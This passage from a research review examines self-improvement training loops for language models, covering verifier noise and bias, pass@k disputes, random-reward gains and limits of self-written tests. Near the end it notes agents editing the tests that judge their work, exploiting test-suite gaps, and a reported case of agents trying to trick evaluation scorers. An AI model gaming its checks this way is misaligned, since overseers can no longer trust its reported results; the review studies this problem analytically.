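Sharpening therefore helps, on average over questions, when the model's log-loss on the right answers is below its entropy, meaning the model is less confident than its accuracy warrants. For the two prompts above, the average loss is 0.86 nats and the average entropy is 0.64, so slight sharpening makes the loss worse. A developer can calculate the entropy from the model alone but needs the right answers to calculate the loss. A training loop can therefore improve the model without outside labels, but the developer can't tell whether it has without checking against the right answers.

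On-policy self-distillation without a reference solution is a clear example of a useful transformation. In Adhinarta and colleagues' control experiment, the model's slower answers in thinking mode were already much more accurate than its quick ones, and the student learned to imitate them. Accuracy in thinking mode rose only slightly, so the training mostly made an existing ability available in another mode.

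That ability came from earlier training, and the other successes seem to have as well. Song and colleagues suspect that most models had seen mathematical checking during pretraining but not Sudoku checking, which would explain why so few could improve at Sudoku. In Qiu and colleagues' theory, the guarantee is limited by how well the pretrained model fits the truth. Majority voting works where training has already made the right answer more probable than any single wrong one. In each case, whether the transformation improves the model depends on text, answers and corrections that people produced before the loop began.

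Such a transformation cannot correct some errors. If the town model gives "wet" and "dry" a probability of 0.5 each, any transformation of those two numbers that treats both labels alike leaves them at 0.5. Labels from a rain gauge would correct the error in one round.

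## Do outside labels add new abilities or only reweight existing ones?

Filtering can't select a correct answer that the model never samples, and GRPO can't reward one. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that questions just beyond a model's reach therefore give it no signal, even though it has the most to learn from them.

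Strictly speaking, training only reweights. A neural network gives every text a nonzero probability, so the successor's distribution is always the old one multiplied by some set of weights, even if the successor learned from a teacher's solutions. The useful question is whether labels let a model solve problems it would almost never have solved in a realistic number of attempts.

### How success on easy problems reaches hard ones

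The limit on filtering applies to one question in one round. Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right with probability 0.5, so its pass rate on an n-step problem is 0.5ⁿ. It solves two-step problems 25% of the time but ten-step problems only 0.1% of the time. If training on two-step problems raises the chance of getting a step right to 0.9, the pass rate on ten-step problems rises to 35%, even though the model never trained on a correct ten-step solution. The next round samples from this improved model and can train on ten-step problems directly. This works only if the network uses the same parameters for the steps of easy and hard problems.

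Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, study when labels on final answers can teach a model to combine skills it already has. In their mathematical model, the language model picks one of a fixed set of skills at each step, and a verifier checks only the end result. Whether training makes a skill more likely at a given step depends on the *task-advantage ratio*:

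ρ = P(success | the model picks this skill) / P(success | it picks another)

Training reinforces the skill if ρ is above 1 and suppresses it if ρ is below 1. If the right skill has a clear advantage at every step, training finds the correct sequence in a number of iterations that grows with the square of the sequence's length. Without that advantage, training can take exponentially long or settle on a worse sequence.

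For example, suppose a model can either set up an equation or guess. If 60% of its equations and 20% of its guesses give the right answer, ρ for setting up an equation is 3. If a weaker model guesses equally well but only 5% of its equations give the right answer, its ρ is 0.25, so training on the same perfectly accurate labels teaches it to guess.

### The pass@k dispute

Most of the evidence on this question uses pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models were better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model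 was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at k = 128.

More attempts also make a lucky guess more likely, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On the school problems in GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems on which its accuracy was below 5%, and for 24 of them at least one solution was sound. The researchers also found that the trained models' solutions were already within the base models' sampling distributions. They concluded that training made models find these solutions more efficiently, and that the base model limited what the trained model could do.

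Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while lowering its chance of solving a problem in many attempts, because the model uses the same parameters for every problem. Suppose training raises the pass rate on one problem from 0.5 to 0.95 but lowers it on another from 0.02 to 0.001. Average pass@1 rises from 26% to 48%, while average pass@256 (the chance that at least one of 256 attempts is correct) falls from nearly 100% to 61%.

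Some reported crossovers are weak evidence of this. In a run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 of Qwen3-14B by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The paper concludes that such training lets the model solve essentially no problems that the base model couldn't, but on a 30-problem test, that drop in pass@64 is a single problem. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) requires the trained model to be significantly ahead at some smaller k and significantly behind at some larger k on the same prompts. It also warns that tight token limits cut off more of the base model's answers, which can create or hide a crossover.

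Other work reports that training can add new abilities. The survey by Yang and colleagues cites ProRL, a study of prolonged training in which models kept gaining abilities on some difficult coding tasks and unfamiliar problems but levelled off on others. Yang and colleagues think the severity of the limit depends on the starting model, the task and the length of training.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked at individual word choices. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and built a hybrid that runs both the base model and the trained model at every step. Where the two models' most likely next tokens differ, the hybrid uses the trained model's token. At all other steps, about 96% of the total, it samples from the base model. They repeated the test with an 8B model. The table shows pass@k in percent on 120 AIME problems.

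| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| 4B, trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| 4B, hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |
| 8B, base | 19.8 | 38.6 | 50.2 | 68.3 |
| 8B, trained | 28.3 | 50.1 | 57.4 | 66.8 |
| 8B, hybrid | 27.2 | 51.7 | 58.3 | 72.5 |

The trained 4B model lost its lead only at k = 256. The hybrid kept most of the gain in accuracy and was significantly ahead of the trained model at k = 256, though its lead over the base model could be due to chance. So what the model learned from labels was useful on more problems than its own pass@256 suggests, and learning it did not require losing variety. Zhang and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that training created new lines of reasoning.

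To separate the effect of labels from that of sharpening alone, they also sharpened the base models without labels, by sampling from the fourth power of the models' output probabilities. On the easier MATH-500 problems, this recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain from reinforcement learning, and on AIME it gave no consistent gain. Forcing the 4B base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35%. But a rule that inserted "Wait", another of the trained model's habits, at fixed kinds of places cut accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. The trained model had learned where such words help, which is still a reweighting of the base model's outputs, but one that neither the sharpening nor the fixed rules reproduced.

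In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues still described the underlying question as debated. The results so far suggest that ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems greatly improves accuracy but leaves the range of problems a model can solve within a few hundred samples roughly unchanged. This is a more modest conclusion than the one Yue and colleagues drew. The results don't show that longer training, or training on other tasks, must have the same limit.

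### Labels and demonstrations

A label identifies which outputs are right, while a demonstration is an output written by a person or another model. Label-conditioned training keeps Q(x|y), the model's own distribution within each label. Training on a teacher's correct solutions instead moves the model towards D(x|correct), where D is the teacher's distribution, and this may favour solutions the model would hardly ever write. In Amin and colleagues' loop, the checking program supplies labels and the weak labeler supplies demonstrations, so even a model that starts with no correct answers can improve.

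Right-or-wrong verdicts and worked solutions also differ in how much information they carry. A verdict carries at most one bit, and at a pass rate of 0.1% it carries only about 0.011 bits on average. A worked solution that the model assigns a probability of 2⁻²⁰⁰ carries 200 bits, though many of them concern wording rather than mathematics.

Yue and colleagues found that learning from a stronger teacher, unlike reinforcement learning, could expand the set of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues combined the two. In each of three rounds, they drew up to 256 samples per problem to find out which problems the model could solve. They then chose 10 problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and 10 that it failed to solve in 256, and fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to these 20 before running GRPO. Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, pass@256 rose by 9.8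 points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. They also chose the GRPO problems by difficulty, so the teacher's solutions may not account for the whole gain.

For a closer comparison, *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds on problems from one shared stream, 256 per round. In one arm, the model wrote the solutions and an answer key filtered them, as in STaR. In another, the model wrote the solutions and its own majority vote filtered them. In a third, gpt-oss-120b, a much larger model, wrote the solutions and the answer key filtered them. The two arms with the answer key had the same labels and differed in which model wrote the solutions.

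They also ran the same tests on an untrained copy of the model. Between two runs with one greedy answer to each of 200 problems, this frozen model seemed to learn 6 problems and forget 9, mostly because of how the server batches requests. A common measure of new ability counts the problems with no correct answer in k samples before training and at least one afterwards. With 128 samples, the frozen model "gained" 7 of 25 AIME problems. This is to be expected, since a problem with a constant pass rate of 0.5% has a 53% chance of producing no correct answer in 128 samples, and then a 47% chance of producing at least one in the next 128.

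Xu and colleagues therefore pooled 11 evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 samples per problem, and tested each problem's improvement against that baseline. With this test, the frozen model showed no gains. The table groups the 60 AIME problems by how often the untrained model solved them in those samples, and shows how many improved significantly in each training run.

| Solutions written by | Filter | Runs | Change in accuracy (points) | Never solved (10) | Solved 1–5 times (12) | Solved more often (38) |
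|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Majority vote | 3 | −1.5 to +3.3 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 3–17 |
| The model | Answer key | 1 | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| The larger teacher | Answer key | 3 | +13.0 to +15.8 | 2–4 | 6–7 | 25–26 |

On the 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times, training on the teacher's solutions led to improvement on 8 to 11 per run, while training on the model's own solutions led to improvement on at most 2. A regression showed that this advantage was larger than the teacher's overall gain would predict. On the ten problems the untrained model never solved, the teacher's solutions led to improvement in 5 cases across runs and the model's own in 2, a difference that is not significant. The experiment therefore shows that demonstrations help much more on problems a model rarely solves, but not whether they are necessary for problems it never solves.

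Filtering by the answer key did no better here than filtering by majority vote, but the comparison is weak. In a related arm that used the vote as a reward, the vote was right on about 77% of problems, so the two filters probably kept many of the same solutions. Training also lasted only about 270 steps and changed only a small set of added parameters.

Self-training also made the model worse at some problems. Out of 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, the model trained on answers filtered by the answer key had 106 that it solved more than half the time before training but less than half the time afterward. The frozen model had about 8 such drops. The trained model's average accuracy still rose by 5.6 points.

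### Gains from random rewards

A frozen model controls for noise in the tests. Measuring what the labels contributed requires a control model that is also trained, but on labels with the information removed. Shao and colleagues ran such experiments in 2025. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, reports that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that rewarding only the format, or even incorrect answers, also produced large gains in this model family. If the effects add up, information about which answers were right accounts for only 7.7 of the 29.1 points.

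A random reward should have no effect on average, because its expected value is the same for every output and the updates cancel, as they do in plain self-sampled training. Something else must therefore give the updates a direction, and researchers disagree about what it is.

One possible explanation is clipping, a part of GRPO that stops an update from pushing a token's probability too far. If the limit is 1.2 times the old probability, a token at 0.05 stops being pushed up at 0.06, but a token at 0.9 can never reach its limit, which would be 1.08. This would favour what the model already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes reasoning in code. Critics calculate that the bias is too small to matter and attribute the gains to the strength of the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates with random rewards mainly change the model's entropy.

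Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. Consistent with contamination, the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, and only correct rewards gave stable gains on an uncontaminated benchmark.

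Memory can't be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. They compared two checkpoints saved during OLMo-2's original training, one from the end of general pre-training and one from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more task-focused data. Both checkpoints trained on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs for each of two sets of answers. On average, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points with one set and 2.9 with the other, while the later checkpoint gained 4.5 and 13.7. The instructions also mattered. When random tokens replaced the questions but the prompt still asked for a maths solution, the best of 32 runs raised a mid-training checkpoint's score from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without that instruction, no run scored above 23%.

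One run trained with random rewards reached 80%, but picking out the best run requires checking answers against outside labels. The average gains are therefore a better measure of what random rewards do on their own.

Training on true labels can also improve different models by very different amounts. Two OLMo checkpoints that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. The size of a gain is therefore weak evidence of what the labels contributed, unless the same model is also trained with uninformative rewards and tested on problems it can't have memorised.

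### Labels for parts and labels for wholes

Some loops build their own demonstrations from smaller pieces. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, the model answers the parts of a larger problem, and a rule supplied by the researchers joins the answers into a label for the whole. For example, a model that can work out 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 can train on 1133 + 2244 = 3377. The model might never have produced that answer in one attempt, so the rule can supply labels that filtering might never find. Training started with sums of 3 to 7 digits and went up to 23 digits over eight rounds, and the model learned to add reliably well beyond the starting range. Training on the model's direct answers to the longer sums achieved little or nothing.

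Let ε be the chance that at least one part is wrong, and ξ the chance that the rule gives a wrong result even when all the parts are right. The share of wrong labels is then at most ε + ξ. With three parts that are each wrong 5% of the time and a rule that fails 2% of the time, at most 17% of the labels are wrong. These labels are more accurate than the model's own answers if the model gets more than 17% of whole problems wrong by itself.

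Errors in the parts can stop progress early. In a route-finding task on grids of connected rooms, a model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms reached 80.9% on grids of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% reached only 19.4%. The rule for combining parts can also fail. Joining sums gives wrong answers when a carry crosses the boundary between blocks, and the loop kept improving only with those cases filtered out.

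Even when every label is correct, the training data can lack a pattern the model needs. Another task was to find the longest run of one symbol in a string. Joining 01111 and 11200 creates a run of six 1s, but the labelling rule takes the longer of the two parts' runs and gives four. If a filter removes such cases, every remaining label is right, but no string left has a run longer than those in its parts. The model's accuracy fell almost to zero on strings where the joined run was three symbols longer than either part's. The same gap appeared in a programming task, where the model learned to chain shell commands. Its accuracy was 88% on chains of commands it had seen chained in training, but 46% on chains of commands it had practised only on their own.

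Composed labels don't have to be perfect to help reinforcement learning start. On a task with five string operations in a row, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning never sampled a correct answer, so it never received a reward. After a short warm-up on composed labels, 77% of which were correct, the model improved steadily with the same training.

### Learnable information gain

A loop can also run out of new material. To detect this, Wang and colleagues define the *learnable information gain* of a round. They fit a small language model to the questions and answers from round t − 1, and use it to measure the average log-loss on the text of both rounds:

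C(t) = log-loss on round t − log-loss on round t − 1

If the small model fits the earlier round exactly, C(t) equals the KL divergence from the new round's distribution to the old one, plus the change in entropy. It is near zero when the new text resembles the old. In a typical run, C(t) is positive while accuracy rises, approaches zero as accuracy levels off, and stays there as accuracy declines. In the 15-round loop whose accuracy peaked in round 4, C(t) reached zero in round 3. After the peak, pass@8 fell from 75.4% to 55.6%, and the number of distinct correct solutions per problem fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

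Their rule stops training once C(t) has stayed below a tenth of its initial value for two rounds. Average accuracy on MATH across six self-training methods was 46.3% with this rule, compared with 39.0% after all 15 rounds. Using accuracy on held-out problems to decide when to stop, which requires true answers, gave 47.0%.

But C(t) measures how new the model's outputs are, not whether they are correct. Suppose a model of a town's weather goes from writing "wet" half the time to the correct 80%. A model fitted to the earlier round needs one bit to encode either word, so C(t) is zero even though the error is gone. If the model instead goes from 80% to 50%, C(t) is 0.6 bits, which looks like progress even though the model has become less accurate.

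Once C(t) has run out, Wang and colleagues' method can continue on outside data, but they took only the questions from that data. The model still wrote the answers, and its majority vote decided which counted as right. The gain from this phase is evidence that new problems help a stalled loop, but it doesn't measure what true answers or worked solutions would have added.

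## What happens when the labels are wrong, biased or shaped by the model?

Label-conditioned training moves a model towards whatever its labels describe, even when they are wrong. The harm from wrong labels depends partly on how many there are, but more on what causes them. Random errors tend to cancel out over many examples, while systematic errors push the model in the same direction every round. If the model can affect its own labels, training can make a previously accurate source inaccurate.

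### Random errors

If a verifier accepts right answers at rate a and wrong ones at rate b, but otherwise errs at random, keeping only the accepted answers multiplies the odds of a right answer by a/b, as it does when a model checks its own work. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, if 20% of a model's answers are right, 43% of the accepted ones will be. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) extends this to several checks. If their errors are independent given whether the answer is right, the ratios multiply, so a second check with the same rates raises the share to 69% and a third to 87%. Running one verifier three times helps much less if it repeats its mistakes.

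When are filtered labels good enough to train a new model on? Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, answer this for a simple case. A generator sorts points into two classes and gets a share p of them wrong. A verifier filters the results, and a linear classifier trains on what is left. The filter keeps (1 − p)a right labels for every pb wrong ones, so the right ones are in the majority when

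p < p* = 1/(1 + b/a)

With unlimited data, the new classifier matches the best possible classifier on every point if p is below p*, and on none if p is above it. Without a filter, a = b and the threshold p* is one half. A perfect verifier raises it to 1. The verifier above has a threshold of 0.75, so labels from a generator that is wrong 80% of the time would still ruin the classifier. A second independent check would raise the threshold to 0.9 and make the same generator usable.

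The change is this abrupt because there are only two classes and unlimited data to average over. In simulations with finite data, the amount of data also mattered. With one weak verifier, training on about 10,000 selected examples gave a better classifier than training on more.

Feng and colleagues also tried an arithmetic task. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on 200,000 examples to compute the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices. (Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space.) Its answers were within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. The model could often produce a good answer but not pick it out. A search that kept its 50 most probable answers included a good one for 60.4% of matrices, but the answer it ranked first was good for only 19.2%.

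They then trained new models from scratch on this model's answers. With ten million unverified examples, 50 times the original training set, the new model did worse than its generator. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. Noisy verifiers that kept all the good answers and some bad ones gave results in between. The new model overtook the generator at a p* of about 0.65, where the verifier kept roughly 54% of the bad answers. This agrees only loosely with the theory, which predicts a crossover near the generator's error rate. That rate was about 80%, though Feng and colleagues call the two close. The task may have tolerated more noise than the theorem allows because eigenvalues can be wrong in many different ways, while a wrong label in a two-class problem always favours the same wrong answer.

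A model that writes well isn't necessarily a good verifier. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on an eighth of the available news articles and had it summarise all of them. Selecting summaries with a fine-tuned Llama-3, which wrote better summaries, worked about as well as selecting at random. Letting Llama-2 select from its own summaries worked better. The researchers attribute that gain to the selection of articles, since the new articles brought in outside information and Llama-2 tended to select ones that were easy to learn from.

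In reinforcement learning, the relevant quantity is a difference instead of a ratio. If the pass rate is p, the average reward from a noisy verifier is

pa + (1 − p)b = b + p(a − b)

and its gradient is (a − b)∇p. Random errors therefore shrink the average push towards right answers without changing its direction, as long as a is greater than b. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) calls this difference J. When J is positive, noise mainly slows learning. At zero, learning stalls, and below zero the model unlearns what it knew. Programming experiments with artificial noise reproduced the boundary at zero.

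This is easier to meet than Feng and colleagues' threshold, because their classifier is trained on a single batch. In a loop, the improved model generates the next batch, so a verifier that raises the odds only slightly can keep raising them.

### Right answers marked wrong

Real verifiers rarely make purely random mistakes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) separates errors in the reference answer from errors in the program that compares answers with it, and notes that both are often systematic. It also ensures that its deliberately wrong labels are actually wrong, because labels written by a weaker model can be right by accident, which would make training look more tolerant of noise than it is.

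Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured how often a comparison program rejects right answers. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer more than 250,000 problems and checked the answers with Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based program. Of the 226,000 answers it marked wrong, 38.5% were right according to both of the language models that rechecked them. A manual review of 200 of these cases found that the language models had misjudged one. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as writing an interval as an inequality.

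During GRPO training on 5,000 hard problems, the checking program wrongly rejected an average of about 20% of the model's answers. Early on, it found no right answer among the eight attempts for 50% of problems, while language models checking the same attempts found none for only 35%. GRPO therefore learned nothing from the 15% of problems where only the language models found a right answer, because the program had marked every attempt wrong. Adding a small language model to recheck rejected answers sped up training and raised pass rates by up to 10% on a benchmark of hard-to-verify problems.

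A program that checks answers can reject a correct one because it doesn't recognise the notation. Such errors depend on how the answer is written, so more samples don't average them out. Training then rewards a model for using notation the program recognises as well as for solving the problem. This does little harm if users can read that notation, but it is a simple example of a model adapting to the verifier's errors.

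### What a biased verifier teaches

Suppose morning temperatures in a town average 10.0°C, with a standard deviation of 1°C. A model trained on a few real readings estimates the average at 9.5. It generates new readings, and a verifier whose own estimate is 10.2 accepts those within 1.5°C of that value. The average of the accepted readings becomes the next model's estimate. With unlimited samples, the estimate goes from 9.50 to 9.83 and then to 10.00, which is almost exactly right. Each further round makes it worse, as it moves to 10.09 and then approaches 10.2.

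Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, prove that this happens in linear regression. Each observation is y = x·θ* + noise, where θ* is the true set of coefficients. The verifier's beliefs have a centre θc, and it accepts a generated point when

|y − x·θc| ≤ r‖x‖ + σc

Here r sets how selective the verifier is, σc is its allowance for noise, and the distance between θ* and θc is its bias. The verifier outputs only yes or no for each point, without giving the value of θc. The first model is fit to real data, and each later model is fit only to the points from the previous model that the verifier accepted.

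The early gain comes mostly from lower variance. If chance had put the first estimate at 10.5 instead of 9.5, one round would have moved it to 10.36. Two models that began 1.0°C apart are then only about 0.54 apart, so the luck of the first sample matters less. In the temperature case, with n₀ real readings and n₁ accepted synthetic ones, the expected squared error (in units of the noise variance) changes as follows, apart from smaller terms:

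before: 1/n₀  after: m₁² + (m₁m₃ + m₂²)/n₀ + m₂/n₁

The constants m₁ and m₃ reflect the verifier's bias and are zero if it has none. m₂ reflects how much the filter narrows the spread and is always below 1. For an unbiased verifier with the same limits, m₂ is about 0.55, and with 100 real readings and 1,000 synthetic ones the error falls from 0.010 to 0.0036. The verifier centred on 10.2 adds about 0.008 to the error through m₁², which cancels the gain. This added error doesn't shrink as n₀ grows, so a slightly biased verifier helps a model trained on little data but harms one trained on a lot.

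Yi and colleagues' second theorem covers many rounds. For some constant ρ below 1, and a single coefficient, the expected squared distance from the verifier's centre after k rounds satisfies

E(θₖ − θc)² ≤ ρ²ᵏ E(θ₀ − θc)² + sampling noise

The influence of the starting model shrinks geometrically. If the number of accepted samples per round grows without limit, the noise term vanishes too, and the model converges to the verifier's centre. A stricter verifier speeds up convergence but doesn't change where the model ends up. Without a verifier, as in exact copying, the model has no fixed point to converge to. So the loop improves the model in the long run only if the verifier's centre is closer to the truth than the first model was. The gain formula sets the same condition for a biased label source.

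The simulations match the theorems closely. Over 60 rounds, the fitted coefficients converged to the verifier's centre when the verifier was biased, and kept approaching their true values when it was unbiased. Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits. In each round, a verifier trained on 60,000 real digits kept the most realistic tenth of the generator's output for each digit. After 40 rounds, the generator's best score on a standard measure of distance from real images (lower is better) was 21.17, against 17.56 for a generator trained directly on all 60,000 digits. With verifiers trained on fewer digits, the generator stopped improving earlier or got worse, and without any verifier its images deteriorated badly.

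In a third experiment, a small language model wrote news summaries, and a filter kept the one-eighth of them that shared the most words with human-written summaries. Test scores rose for several rounds and then levelled off. Because the filter used the human-written summaries, the experiment provides little evidence about biased verifiers, although word overlap is a rather crude measure of summary quality.

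### Blind spots

A verifier's bias is hard to notice when people use the same verifier to monitor progress. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies a system in which a cheap model answers questions, a second model accepts or rejects each answer, and a stronger model replaces the rejected ones. The replacements become training data for the cheap model.

Suppose the cheap model is wrong on 40% of questions and the verifier accepts 30% of those wrong answers. Then 28% of all answers are errors that the verifier catches, and 12% are errors that it misses. The loop trains only on the errors the verifier catches. If that training removes all of those errors and changes nothing else, the model's error rate falls from 40% to 12%, but the loop measures it as zero because the verifier accepts every remaining error.

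Learning to avoid some errors may also remove similar ones that the verifier misses. Rajput and colleagues tested this in a small artificial classification task. At the start, 33% of answers were wrong but accepted by the imperfect verifier. Training on corrections lowered the error in delivered answers to 25%. Training on both corrections and accepted answers lowered it only to 30%, because some of the accepted answers were wrong. The imperfect verifier's estimate of the error stayed near 5% throughout. A training loop with a perfect verifier reached zero error.

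Experiments with real language models could not show the same floor, because training on corrections made the tested students worse. The monitoring failure did appear in a loop with a 7-billion-parameter student. The verifier's estimate of the error rate stayed near 3%, while the true rate, measured with an answer key that the loop never used, ranged from 14% to 32%. That was a single training run, but the gap is too large to blame on chance.

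Measurements made without any training are firmer. GPT-4o mini, used as the verifier on school mathematics, accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a student with half a billion parameters and 55% of those from one with 14 billion. Better students make subtler mistakes, but they also make fewer, so this doesn't mean that more errors reach users. On harder problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of wrong answers, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini accepted between 5% and 9%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, so it must have rejected some right ones.

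Checks with different blind spots work better than more checks of the same kind. In the artificial task, requiring four verifiers with independent blind spots to agree lowered the error floor from 25% to 14%. Auditing a random 40% of answers lowered it only to 22%, because most of the audited answers were ones the verifier could already judge. A much smaller random audit can still measure the true error rate, which can't be computed from the verifier's verdicts alone.

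### How much reward can a wrong verifier cost?

Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, give a simple bound. Let V be the distribution of outcomes according to the verifier and V* the true one, and let every reward lie between −C and C. The average reward under V can differ from the average under V* by at most 2C times the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that V and V* give to any event. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that this distance is at most √(ε/2) when KL(V||V*) is at most ε nats. Therefore

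true average reward ≥ measured average reward − C√(2ε)

After the temperature model converges to the verifier's average of 10.2, its divergence from the truth is 0.2²/2 = 0.02 nats, so any score between −1 and 1 can look at most 0.2 better than it really is. This limit is proportional to the square root of the divergence, so halving the limit requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

Ding and Wang call the result a floor on what such loops can achieve, but the inequality limits the damage and doesn't prove that any occurs. It also applies only to the outcomes being scored. A verifier may be nearly perfect on the original model's outputs and much less accurate on outputs that training has selected for high verifier scores, so measuring ε once, before training, gives a developer no guarantee about the trained model.

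### When the model can affect the label

Labels can stop being independent of the model even if nobody changes the labelling procedure. A judge that developers retrain on the model's recent outputs may come to share the model's habits. A coding agent may edit the tests that decide whether its program works. Reference answers taken from the web may include text that an earlier version of the model wrote. A person's rating can depend on how persuasive the answer is.

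A label source's past accuracy is a poor guide to its future accuracy when the model can learn to exploit its errors. A test suite that now catches 99% of bugs may later catch none if the agent learns which cases the suite leaves out. By contrast, a rain gauge that is right on 99% of days stays that accurate after a model trains on its readings.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves an extreme version of this. A gate is a program that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed replacement for an agent. Ideally it would accept every real improvement and nothing else, but every possible gate is wrong about some proposal. Suppose the current agent outputs 0 and the goal is to output 1. For any gate, we can write a replacement that runs the gate on the replacement's own code, then outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it.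 (A theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.) If the gate accepts the replacement, it has accepted something no better than the current agent. If it rejects the replacement, it has turned down an improvement.

Letting the gate make random choices doesn't help, even if it's allowed to be wrong a third of the time. A gate can still be safe by rejecting nearly everything, and it can judge a limited score exactly, such as performance within a fixed running time on a finite list of proposals. But Moser and colleagues also construct a chain of updates in which the limited score rises every time while the true score falls. Real agents needn't resemble these constructions, but any capable agent can predict the gate and behave accordingly. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*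 that in 2026 AI agents tried to find out how their evaluations were scored and to trick the scorer.

### How much can self-written tests show?

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, state a limit that doesn't depend on clever self-reference. Let P₊ be the distribution of everything the agent can see when an update is harmless or better, including its own test results, and let P₋ be the distribution when the update makes things worse. A gate that uses only this evidence rejects on some set of observations, which we can call A. It then makes two kinds of mistake:

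- false rejection rate = P₊(A)
- false acceptance rate = 1 − P₋(A)

Adding them gives

false rejections + false acceptances = 1 − [P₋(A) − P₊(A)] ≥ 1 − TV(P₊, P₋)

because the total variation distance, TV, is at least as large as the difference for any particular event. A gate that uses random numbers is an average of gates like this one, so the bound covers it too.

If the agent's tests pass 95% of good updates and 90% of bad ones, and there is no other evidence, the total variation distance is 0.05. The gate's two error rates must then add up to at least 95%, however it combines the evidence. A gate that ignored all evidence would do only slightly worse, with a total of 100%. The same bound limits J, from the noise threshold for reinforcement learning, because J is the acceptance rate for good updates minus the rate for bad ones, which equals one minus the sum of the error rates. J therefore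 cannot exceed the total variation distance, and evidence that looks the same for good and bad updates leaves no signal to learn from.

The inequality also holds for outside evidence. With self-written tests, however, the agent's choices determine the distance, and writing easy tests makes it small. Guo and colleagues note that self-written tests can still be informative.

In one set of experiments, a language model repeatedly edited a program that plays an Atari game, along with the tests for that program. The loop changed software rather than model weights, but the problem of deciding which changes to accept is the same. After ten rounds, the final program played hidden games with slightly altered controls. The experiments covered seven models, with five games each. In all 35 cases, the program scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on its own tests, but in 15 it did worse than random play on the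 hidden games. The altered controls probably explain part of the gap, since the agents had no way to test for them, and some of the games were too hard for the agents.

Guo and colleagues then added an outside check. Before each update, a fixed program compared the new version with the current one on a separate set of hidden games. If the new version was clearly worse, the current version and its tests stayed in place. The agent saw only whether the update was accepted. The table shows average Breakout scores over three runs.

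| Model | No gate | Gate using the agent's tests | Hidden check | Hidden check, scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | timed out | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

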